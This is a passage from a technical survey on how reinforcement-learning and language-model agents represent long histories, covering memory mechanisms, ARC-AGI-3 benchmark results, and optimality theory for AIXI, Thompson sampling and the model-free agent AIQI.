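These scores use the best of 100 evaluations in each run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates, as the reward-trained agent's did in the two navigation tasks. However, the reward-trained agent was also ahead on the average learning curves. The predictive agents used standard settings, except that their summaries had only as many numbers as the reward-trained agent had memory values. They might have done better with larger summaries or with settings tuned for small ones.

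### Should a summary predict or earn reward?

Kar and colleagues argue that prediction is only an intermediate goal, and that accurate prediction may require a large summary. For example, a robot that has to predict its camera images must keep track of the film on a television in the room, even if the film is irrelevant to its task. This leaves less space in a small memory for information the task needs.

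The definition of an information state already allows for this. The summary has to predict only the reward and its own next value, so it can leave out the film. But in their experiments, Subramanian and colleagues trained the summary to predict observations, which they suggest may suit tasks with rare rewards. In those tasks, a summary that only had to predict itself and the reward could stay constant, since it would then predict itself perfectly and be wrong only about the few rewards.

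Prediction gives the agent something to learn from at every step, even when it receives no reward, which may explain a result that favours prediction. Subramanian and colleagues compared their agent with one that had a similar recurrent memory (a neural network that updates an internal summary at each step) but learned from rewards alone. In three small tasks, including CheeseMaze, and in a drone surveillance task, both agents came close to the solutions of planners that knew the rules.

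In RockSample, only the predictive agent succeeded. A rover moves on a 5-by-5 grid with three rocks, which it can check from a distance with a noisy sensor. It earns 20 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. The reward-trained agent got stuck in a local optimum. It may have learned to leave early for the certain 10, since checking a rock doesn't increase its reward until it has learned to remember the result and act on it.

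The two papers' experiments are compatible. The predictive method did well on CheeseMaze in one paper and fell behind in the other, where its summary had only eight numbers. Rewards may be the better training target when memory is very small, and prediction may be better when the agent must gather information long before it becomes useful. But neither paper isolates the effect of the training target, because the agents they compare also use different learning algorithms.

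## How do working agents handle long histories?

Kar and colleagues trained memories with at most eight values. Agents that play video games or operate phones keep far more of the past, usually without a proof that what they keep is enough. Their designers choose a memory mechanism, train the agent with it and measure how well it does.

### Windows, recurrent networks and transformers

*Frame stacking* uses the last k observations as the state. DeepMind's DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network to learn Atari games from the screen in 2013, used the last four frames. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) describes frame stacking as still the most common approach. Frame stacking assumes that the environment is at least roughly a k-th order MDP and that the designer can guess k in advance. Four frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving,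 but in the corridor where a light at the start indicates the correct door, they don't help the agent choose a door once the light is no longer in any of them.

A *recurrent network* can in principle remember the light through a corridor of any length, because it learns its own update rule for a memory of fixed size. Training it to do so is difficult. The usual method, backpropagation through time, traces how the memory at each step affected later results, which requires a record of all those steps. Designers shorten the record to save computation and storage. If they cut it to 16 steps and the doors appear 100 steps after the light, the network gets no signal that storing the light was useful. If the agent keeps learning, each change to the network's parameters also changes what its stored numbers mean. The agent then has to recompute its memory from past observations, and Nangue Tasse and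 colleagues note that recurrent agents therefore typically need a window as well.

A *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps everything in its window and learns which parts to use at each step. The computation grows at least with the square of the window's length, so a window ten times as long takes at least 100 times as much computation. A long window solves only part of the problem. In experiments by Ni and colleagues in 2023, transformers could recall a cue from many steps earlier but struggled to learn which early action had led to a delayed reward. If the agent has to make a detour to see the light, it must both remember the light and discover that the detour leads to the reward.

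### Learning what to drop

With all of these devices, a full window usually drops its oldest observation. This is wasteful if the task depends on only a few observations that are far apart. Nangue Tasse and colleagues developed *Adaptive Stacking*, in which the agent has a fixed number of slots for observations. At each step, it picks an ordinary action and a slot to empty for the next observation. The agent learns both choices from the same rewards, so designers can use standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

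One experiment compared Adaptive Stacking with frame stacking in a corridor maze. The first cell is green or red, the following cells are grey, and at a blue junction the agent must turn in the direction that the first colour indicated. The agents trained with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO for a million steps in a maze of length 16, and were then tested in a maze of length one million. Frame stacking needs 16 slots for the short maze, and the designer has to know this number. In the long maze, the first colour is no longer in those 16 slots when the agent reaches the junction, so the agent can only guess. Adaptive Stacking needed two slots, whatever the length of the maze and the type of network.

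Two slots are enough because the agent's memory looks the same in every grey cell. If it contains green and grey, for example, the agent only has to learn to delete the grey. But it must do this very reliably, because an agent that deleted the green by mistake once in 1,000 steps would almost certainly lose it long before the end of the million-step maze.

The two-slot memory is not a sufficient state because it doesn't record how far away the junction is. In a maze with three grey cells and γ = 0.9, a final reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.73, 0.81 or 0.90 depending on the cell, and the agent has a single estimate of about 0.81 for all three. The memory is therefore not Q-uniform, but the agent can still act optimally because the best action is the same in every cell. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an optimal policy if the value estimates are unbiased.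 Under further assumptions, the result also holds for agents that learn from one-step targets.

The comparison favours Adaptive Stacking in one respect, because the experimenters knew that two slots were enough and set the memory to that size. In most real tasks nobody knows how many observations matter, and the relevant ones may not stand out as clearly as a green cell among grey ones.

### Language-model agents

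A language-model agent reads a transcript of what has happened so far and writes its next action as text. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, describe an agent of this kind that operates Android phones. Their definitions of history and environment follow Hutter and Dong and colleagues, and make no assumption that either is Markov. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent receives a screenshot, together with an instruction in plain language.
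2. A function ψ turns the history h into a prompt ψ(h) that fits into the model's *context window*, the most text it can process at once. The prompt is the agent state.
3. The model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response may include reasoning.
4. A simple program extracts the action from the response, such as a tap at certain coordinates.

As long as the transcript fits into the window, ψ can leave it unchanged. The policy then depends on the whole history, and nobody has to choose a feature map. An agent that learns by counting visits can't use the whole history as its state, because no history occurs twice. A language model can, because it processes every transcript with the same parameters, so training on one transcript also changes how it responds to similar ones. However, the theorems about tables of values don't cover language models, and the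 network may treat two histories as similar when they require different actions.

An agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it works. If it finds one menu empty and tries another, it does so because the failed attempt is now in the transcript. A fixed policy that depends on the history can therefore act like a learner within a single task.

During training, the reward depends on the result of the whole task. Beechey and colleagues use PPO, which is based on the policy-gradient theorem, and that theorem doesn't need the Markov property. They update the model only on completed episodes. Cutting an episode short would require replacing the missing reward with an estimate from a second network, called a *critic*, whose errors would bias the training.

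Beechey and colleagues still use a critic to assign credit to individual tokens. GRPO, a common alternative, needs no critic because it gives every token in an episode the same credit. If one wrong tap out of thirty ruins a task, all thirty taps get the same blame. Beechey and colleagues argue that this is bound to be harmful in long tasks. But their critic's only input is the prompt, so if ψ has removed something important, the critic gives the same estimate for histories with different prospects.

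On phones, too, the real history can extend beyond the transcript. A full reset takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen between tasks. A file from one task may still be there in the next, and even a full reset can't undo a social media post. Beechey and colleagues treat this persistence as useful practice for the real world, although they still reset the phones completely from time to time. Their experiments tested whether the training system was stable. They plan to have the agent learn to manage its own memory at a later stage.

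### When the transcript outgrows the window

A long task eventually produces more text than the model can read, so ψ has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest messages, as frame stacking does. It can also replace them with a summary written by the model, a process usually called *compaction*, which makes the agent recurrent with text as its memory. Alternatively, the agent can store the full record elsewhere and search it when necessary. Nothing is lost, but a stored detail helps only if the model searches for it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a prize for a method that lets a model search its complete history with code.

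OpenAI compared two of these approaches on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It gets no rules or stated goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

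The official ARC-AGI-3 setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the transcript exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 grids at one character per cell. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

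Keeping the reasoning adds no information about the game beyond what was in the full history, because the model worked it out from what it had seen. An ideal agent could work it out again from the full history, but a real agent has to spend computation on this at every step and may come to a different conclusion each time. The theory of sufficient states deals with information and doesn't account for this computation. In the official setup, the reasoning could also have preserved facts from grids that had already dropped out of the window.

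OpenAI changed both settings at once, so its headline scores don't show how much each contributed. It also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so some of the gain may come from testing the model under familiar conditions. The comparison also can't show how much that training improved the summaries. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied by defending its setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies.

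In September 2026 ARC Prize ran a comparison of its own with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public, for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
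|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters in the adapted setup but makes a large difference in the standard one. This is probably because a model with poor notes has to work out the game repeatedly, and more reasoning helps it do that or write better notes. This doesn't explain why no reasoning did better than a little. The model was evidently able to solve nearly all the games, and it did worse in the standard setup because of how it handled its own history.

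### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51%, and by early July it had risen to 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2% for that model later in July. By November, the leading models were close to the maximum in adapted setups:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
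| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but the score is too high for the standard setup.

The models also learn quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with maximum reasoning and the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels.

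Its notes suggest how it did so. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way the player is facing. This reduces a grid of 4,096 cells to a few variables that matter for the next move. When ARC Prize also let the model run code, it wrote small programs to predict and plan moves in each game, and another to check its predictions against what it observed.

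Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema around this idea. The model chooses which objects and variables describe the game, writes the rules as a program, tests the program against the recorded history and plans with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with its parameters unchanged. Schema also changes how the model plans, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of memory. In addition, the system replayed any game on which it had scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result.

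This is close to what Hutter asked for in 2009, but his programme lacked a good way to generate candidate maps. A pretrained language model can generate a variable such as "the player is carrying a key" on its first attempt.

### Why the bounds didn't predict this

With 16 colours, the number of possible 64-by-64 grids has more than 4,900 digits. Even with ten states, UCRL2 needs billions of steps for a useful guarantee. But these figures are a poor guide to how fast a language model learns puzzle games, because worst-case bounds have to cover environments with no helpful structure. People designed these games for other people to solve. A learner that already expects walls, keys and moving enemies can ignore almost all the rules that a worst-case learner would have to consider.

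The expectations come largely from pretraining, though nobody has measured how much they contribute on ARC-AGI-3. The designers restricted the games to basic notions that don't require schooling, and the games are new, which at least prevents a model from recalling the solutions. But a transcript alone is clearly not enough. ARC Prize lists October 2026 scores of 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open, both language models that can also read long transcripts. Besides prior knowledge, they may differ from the leading models in size and in how much they were trained to play games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which predates these results, argued that the knowledge covered in training limited the reasoning of leading models.

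Prior knowledge doesn't help when there is nothing to base a guess on. If someone sets a combination lock at random, GPT-6.2 Astra can only try one code after another, like any other agent. The success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore consistent with the lower bounds. It is evidence that, for an agent with the right expectations, at least some unfamiliar environments are much easier than the worst case, but no current theorem identifies which ones.

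The games are also easier than many real tasks because, as ARC Prize notes, they are deterministic and have fixed goals. If a program predicts the wrong grid even once, the agent knows that the program is wrong. In a noisy world, the agent would need many observations to tell a wrong rule from chance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expects many problems with open-ended tasks and considers the robustness of its world models the key unknown.

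Finally, a player who gets stuck can restart the level. A mistake uses some extra actions and lowers the score, so exploring is fairly safe. But an agent that tries unfamiliar buttons on someone's phone may send a message it can't take back.

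## What can be proved about agents that consider every computable environment?

The language models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 began with useful expectations about games. Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, begins with some degree of belief in every environment that a computer program could produce. It needs neither the Markov property nor a feature map. No computer can run it, but it shows what an agent could learn with unlimited computation. However, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that without assumptions like the Markov property, it is difficult to prove that an agent is optimal in any objective sense.

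### How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI combines all candidate environments into a single *mixture*, written ξ. Let e stand for an observation and reward together. After the actions a₁…aₜ, the mixture gives the sequence e₁…eₜ the probability

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. The formal class is slightly larger because it also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The weight w(ν) is the agent's prior belief in ν. Hutter's standard choice is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. After a history h, Bayes' rule changes the weight to w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

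AIXI then takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value in the mixture. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation over histories, with ξ in place of the true environment μ. Researchers in this area usually multiply values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1.

The calculation includes what the agent would learn from each action. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while a lever gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, so one pull reveals which. If AIXI assigns a 20% chance to the lever being good, and γ = 0.9, pulling it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56, so AIXI tries it. If the chance is 5%, the pull is worth only 0.48, and AIXI takes the safe action. It will then never pull the lever, because it learns nothing about the lever from the safe action.

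AIXI doesn't need states to recur, because it compares candidate environments rather than repeated visits to the same state. Each candidate assigns a probability to the whole history so far, so every step tests every candidate even if no situation repeats. A short program can represent even the environment that gives a reward whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, so AIXI gives that environment a fairly high weight.

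This works well for pure prediction. Suppose a program of K bits generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the agent always predicts the bit with the higher probability under the mixture. Whenever it is wrong, the candidates that predicted the correct bit had at most half of the remaining weight, so the remaining weight at least halves. That weight can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ, the weight of the true program, so the agent makes at most K mistakes, however far back the dependencies in the sequence reach.

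Acting is harder, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy provably converges to the true value, but its estimates for other policies may stay wrong forever, as in the lever example.

### How a prior can stop exploration

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, so no policy has a higher expected value under its prior. The significance of this result depends on the prior, which is based on the length of the shortest program for each environment. That length depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine). In prediction, the choice of language hardly matters, because if another language makes every program at most seven bits longer, the agent makes at most seven more mistakes.

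Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI. They constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which makes the agent follow an arbitrary computable policy π:

1. Take an ordinary mixture ξ and define a new environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
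2. Form a new mixture in which the punishing environment has weight 1/2 and ξ has weight ε/2. With ε = 0.01, this amounts to a 99% belief in the punishment.
3. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change this belief.
4. A deviation is worth at most 1% of the maximum value. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than that.

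The new prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight. When ε = 0.01, any program for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the new one, so the new machine's programming language is not very strange in that respect.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns 1/3 per step, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. Similarly, it can get stuck in any MDP loop that gives some reward. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem in prediction tasks, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

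The *indifference prior*, another of their constructions, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment. The agent then values all actions equally throughout its life, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard whose definition doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is. Wherever another policy first chooses differently from a policy π, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever for π's choice and 0 forever for the other choice. No other policy can therefore do at least as well as π in every environment. These environments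 are small POMDPs, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between policies even when the class is restricted to POMDPs.

Leike and Hutter suggest that their priors are unnatural, which seems right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. An earlier attempt to find a stationary distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, ended in a proof that no such distribution exists.

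### Does AIXI become optimal in the long run?

A better standard might be whether the agent eventually acts as well as possible in the true environment. At each step, compare the value of its policy with the best value still achievable from its current history. *Asymptotic optimality* requires this gap to go to zero in every environment of a given class. Three versions of the condition matter here:

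| Version | What must go to zero |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap |
| Weak | The average of the gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 |

Under the weak version, an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends making them goes to zero. Under the version in mean, the probability of a serious mistake must go to zero over time. Strong optimality implies both of these, but neither of them implies the other.

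Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. The proof, as Leike presents it, uses an environment where a safe action always earns 1/2 and another action starts a detour without reward. A detour that starts at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future is left, so later detours are longer. For γ = 0.9, a detour that starts at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps.

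1. Suppose AIXI takes detours forever. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which goes to zero.
2. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate at these moments must also go to zero.
3. But the true environment always keeps at least its prior weight w, because it is deterministic and the history never contradicts it. AIXI could earn 1/2 there by playing safe, so its estimate can't fall below w/2.
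4. This is a contradiction, so AIXI takes its last detour at some step t₀.

A second environment is identical to the first until t₀, after which the abandoned action always earns 1. AIXI behaves the same way in both, so in the second it loses 1/2 per step forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

This result is more damaging than the one about dogmatic priors, because it holds for every prior over all computable environments. Under any such prior, the agent eventually stops checking whether the world has changed. Bayes-optimal agents can do better in smaller classes of environments. Hutter proved that they are strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic finite MDPs if their planning horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an MDP from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the growing horizon. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the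 agent even in these MDPs.

### What no deterministic agent can do

The failure isn't specific to Bayesian agents. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves three limits on deterministic agents for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

No agent that considers every computable environment is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable discount function. Take an environment where *up* earns 1/2 and *down* earns 0, and let γ = 0.9. Playing *down* three times in a row loses more than a quarter of the value at the start of the run, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. Now take a second environment that is identical except that, after T, the third *down* in a row and every further one earn 1. The agent never discovers this because it no longer plays *down* three times in a row. It gets at most 0.5, while an agent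 that always plays *down* gets 0.81.

No computable agent is even weakly optimal. If a program chooses the agent's actions, an environment can run the same program to predict each action and give a reward of 1 only for other actions. The agent earns nothing, although a reward of 1 was available at every step. This environment is computable because the agent is. The argument doesn't apply to an uncomputable agent, since the environment would then be uncomputable too and fall outside the class.

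For some discount functions, no agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter weight step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), so an agent at step 1,000 places half of its remaining weight beyond step 2,000. To find out whether a long unrewarding detour now leads to enough reward to be worthwhile, the agent has to explore for a period comparable to its whole life so far. It has to do this repeatedly, so the share of time it spends exploring does not tend to zero.

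For ordinary discounting with a constant γ, they proved that a weakly optimal agent exists. It explores in bursts that become rarer over time, and it is uncomputable, as any weakly optimal agent must be. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore proposed in 2013, extended this result to environments with chance events. It alternates between ordinary Bayesian behaviour and maximising the information it expects to gain.

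Leike stresses that the impossibility results cover only deterministic policies. Randomness helps because an environment can't be designed to anticipate a coin toss. In the first example, an agent could play *down* at step t with probability 1/∛t. This probability goes to zero, and so does the expected reward lost by exploring at any given step. Yet runs of three occur infinitely often, because their probabilities, roughly 1/t at step t, have an infinite sum. In 2016, it was still unknown whether a random policy could be strongly optimal in general. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter presented an agent they described as strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) lists it among the established optimal agents.

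### Traps

Neither randomness nor more computation helps with a trap. Suppose again that an agent must choose between a door to reward 1 forever and a door to reward 0 forever, where the good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected regret after m steps is (1 − p) · m in the first world and p · m in the second. At least one of these is m/2 or more, so no agent can have regret that grows more slowly than time in both worlds, let alone in every computable environment.

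An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite this problem. Behind the bad door, every policy has a value of 0, so whatever policy the agent follows there counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter consider this hard to avoid for any learning agent in environments that aren't ergodic. The standard also leads to reckless exploration. An agent that has to be optimal in every environment must eventually look into every trap, since one of them might contain a large reward. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

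AIXI's reluctance to try actions that probably lead to disaster is thus an advantage when its prior is sensible, but it can also keep AIXI from exploring enough to ever find something better.

### Thompson sampling

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a way to repair AIXI's lack of exploration. The method dates from 1933 and works by acting on a randomly chosen belief instead of the average of all beliefs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied the following version:

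1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

An agent that thinks the lever has a 5% chance of being good now acts as if it were good in 5% of its draws. After 14 draws, it has probably pulled the lever and learned whether it is good. The method also overcomes the dogmatic prior, because some of the environments it draws don't contain the punishment. Once the agent deviates and gets a reward, it can rule out the punishment.

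Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The environments can be non-Markov, partially observable and full of traps, and the discount function hardly matters. If the agent draws an environment that promises too much, the rewards disappoint it and the environment loses weight. An environment that promises too little may survive for a while, but it loses weight whenever the agent draws a better one and earns more than expected. (The full proof uses a different argument, because in a random world disappointing rewards may just be bad luck.)

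The agent isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw for a whole horizon. In an example with a two-step detour, it is repeatedly halfway along the detour when turning back would be better. These moments become rarer but never stop, and with γ = 0.9 the gap from the optimal value is at least 0.045 each time.

More exploration also isn't always better. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.99 per pull. Among 100 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and gets 0.01 less per step than the best machine would pay. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and draws again after every pull tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one. It then needs about 5,000 steps to make up for the reward it lost while searching, which is far longer than an agent with γ = 0.9 looks ahead.

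### When can an agent recover from its mistakes?

Leike and colleagues had to exclude traps to turn asymptotic optimality into a bound on regret. Suppose one agent acts optimally from the start, while another follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. An environment is *recoverable* if the difference between their expected values from step t on goes to zero as t grows.

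In a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero. The theorem also requires the discount weights to be positive and decreasing, and the agent's horizon to grow more slowly than its age.

A constant γ meets these requirements but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in one place and nothing elsewhere, and bad decisions have left it ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, the walk back reduces the value by 65%, however late it happens. If step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. The same walk then reduces the value by about 5% after 10,000 steps and 0.5% after a million. With a growing horizon of this kind, every finite POMDP in which the agent can always return to the states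 that matter is recoverable.

Small regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality. If one action earns 1 and another earns 0, an agent that takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has lost only 20 after a million steps. But with γ = 0.9, its policy's value is at least 0.1 below the optimum each time it is about to take the bad action, which happens infinitely often.

Recoverability applies to far more environments than the finite diameter in UCRL2's regret bound, since it doesn't require a finite number of states. But the theorem doesn't bound how quickly the agent learns, so an agent could meet its guarantee and still perform badly for an arbitrarily long time. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

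### Predicting returns instead of the world

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all plan using models of the environment. Practical agents are often model-free, but until recently nobody had proved that such an agent could be optimal in general environments. Kim and Lee proved it for an agent called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). Like AIXI, AIQI averages over a large class of hypotheses, but its hypotheses predict only how much reward will follow an action.

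The agent predicts its *return* over the next H steps:

R = (1 − γ) · ( rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ᴴ₋₁ )

Here rₜ is the reward that follows action aₜ. The agent rounds R down to a multiple of 1/M, which leaves M possible values. With M = 10, a return of 0.537 becomes 0.5. The agent then treats the rounded return z as one more symbol in its history and predicts it from everything before it.

The difficulty is that returns arrive late. With H = 3, an agent about to act at step 21 doesn't yet know the returns of steps 19 and 20, because they depend on future rewards. Kim and Lee therefore insert a return only every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 4, the agent inserts the returns of steps 17, 13, 9 and so on, all of which it knows. The sequence ends like this:

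… a₁₇ z₁₇ e₁₇ a₁₈ e₁₈ a₁₉ e₁₉ a₂₀ e₂₀ a₂₁

The next symbol to predict is z₂₁. At step 22, the agent uses a separate predictor, whose sequence contains the returns of steps 18, 14, 10 and so on. It needs N predictors altogether. At each step, it predicts the return for every possible action and takes the action with the highest average prediction. With a small probability τ, it takes a random action instead.

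### Why this becomes nearly optimal

Kim and Lee proved that for any tolerance ε, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its value is eventually within ε of the best achievable value. They call this strong asymptotic ε-optimality. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires M = 1,000 possible returns, a horizon of H = 66 steps, N = 104 predictors and random actions at most 0.1% of the time.

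1. If the hypotheses include the true one, Bayesian updating makes the predicted returns converge to the true probabilities. The agent then knows the Q-values of its own policy, apart from errors of at most 0.001 each for rounding and for cutting off the return after 66 steps.
2. The agent takes the action that looks best, except for its random actions. Changing a single action could therefore improve its value by at most about 0.006.
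3. The gap to the optimal policy is at most this one-step gain plus γ times the expected gap at the next step. Applying this repeatedly adds up to at most 0.006/(1 − 0.9) = 0.06.
4. The proof looks 39 steps ahead. What happens after that adds at most 0.02, and the remaining prediction error can add another 0.02, which gives 0.1.

AIQI conditions on its whole history, so it can't get stuck like the memoryless agent in Pendrith and McGarity's game. But step 3 requires accurate predictions even after sequences of actions that AIQI almost never takes. AIQI's random actions give every such sequence a positive probability, and the extra N − H steps between inserted returns let the proof cover these sequences.

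The probabilities involved are so small that, with two actions and the settings above, the proof works only once the predictor's error has fallen below about 10⁻¹²⁹. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens, though the threshold is probably much stricter than necessary. The theorem shows that a model of the world isn't necessary for near-optimal behaviour in the limit, but not that AIQI learns in a reasonable time.

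Constant exploration is also dangerous near a trap. If a robot always has two actions and one of them would send it off a cliff, acting at random 0.1% of the time gives it an even chance of falling within about 1,400 steps. The theorem still holds, because once the robot has fallen, no other policy would do better.

Kim and Lee applied the same argument to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI learns a model of the environment and another of its own behaviour, and uses both to estimate its Q-values. The original proof that it becomes optimal relied on strong assumptions. Kim and Lee showed that Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal without those assumptions if it takes random actions at a small rate.

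### The grain of truth

The proof for AIQI assumes that its hypotheses include the true distribution of returns. This condition, called *grain of truth*, is harder to satisfy for AIQI than for AIXI. AIXI predicts the environment, so it is enough that the environment is computable. AIQI predicts its own future rewards, which depend on its future actions and therefore on its predictions. The class of hypotheses must therefore contain one that correctly describes an agent built from that same class. If the class consists of all computable predictors, the agent that averages over them is uncomputable, so the true distribution may not be in the class.

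The known solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. This could easily lead to a paradox, because a program might query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 and then do the opposite of the answer, making both "yes" and "no" wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. With such an oracle, the class of all predictors that can use it contains the true one, provided the environment also needs nothing stronger than the oracle. AIQI must also be able to break ties at random.

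The same problem arises when several learning agents share a world, because each is part of the others' environment. Ordinary AIXI considers only computable environments, so it gives no weight to a world that contains another AIXI. Leike describes a class of policies, built with a reflective oracle, that contains a grain of truth for such worlds. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. Kim and Lee proved a similar result for groups of AIQI agents.

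Reflective oracles aren't computable, but some are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of answers that eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike showed that AIXI isn't limit computable, but that approximations within any chosen ε of its value are limit computable.

### What AIQI can't learn from others

AIXI has one advantage over AIQI. Hutter proved in 2002 that if experience from another policy is informative enough for at least one agent to learn to act optimally, then AIXI also learns to act optimally. Kim and Lee call this property *self-optimizing* and show that AIQI doesn't have it.

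Their counterexample is a game with short rounds. A player who presses button 1 at every step of a round gets a reward of 1. A player who starts with button 1 but presses another button later gets nothing. Starting with any other button guarantees a small reward, say 0.2. Suppose the recorded player, after starting with button 1, completes the sequence only 10% of the time. In the records, starting with button 1 then gives an average reward of 0.1, while starting with any other button gives 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and avoids button 1, so it gets about 0.2 per round when it could get 1.

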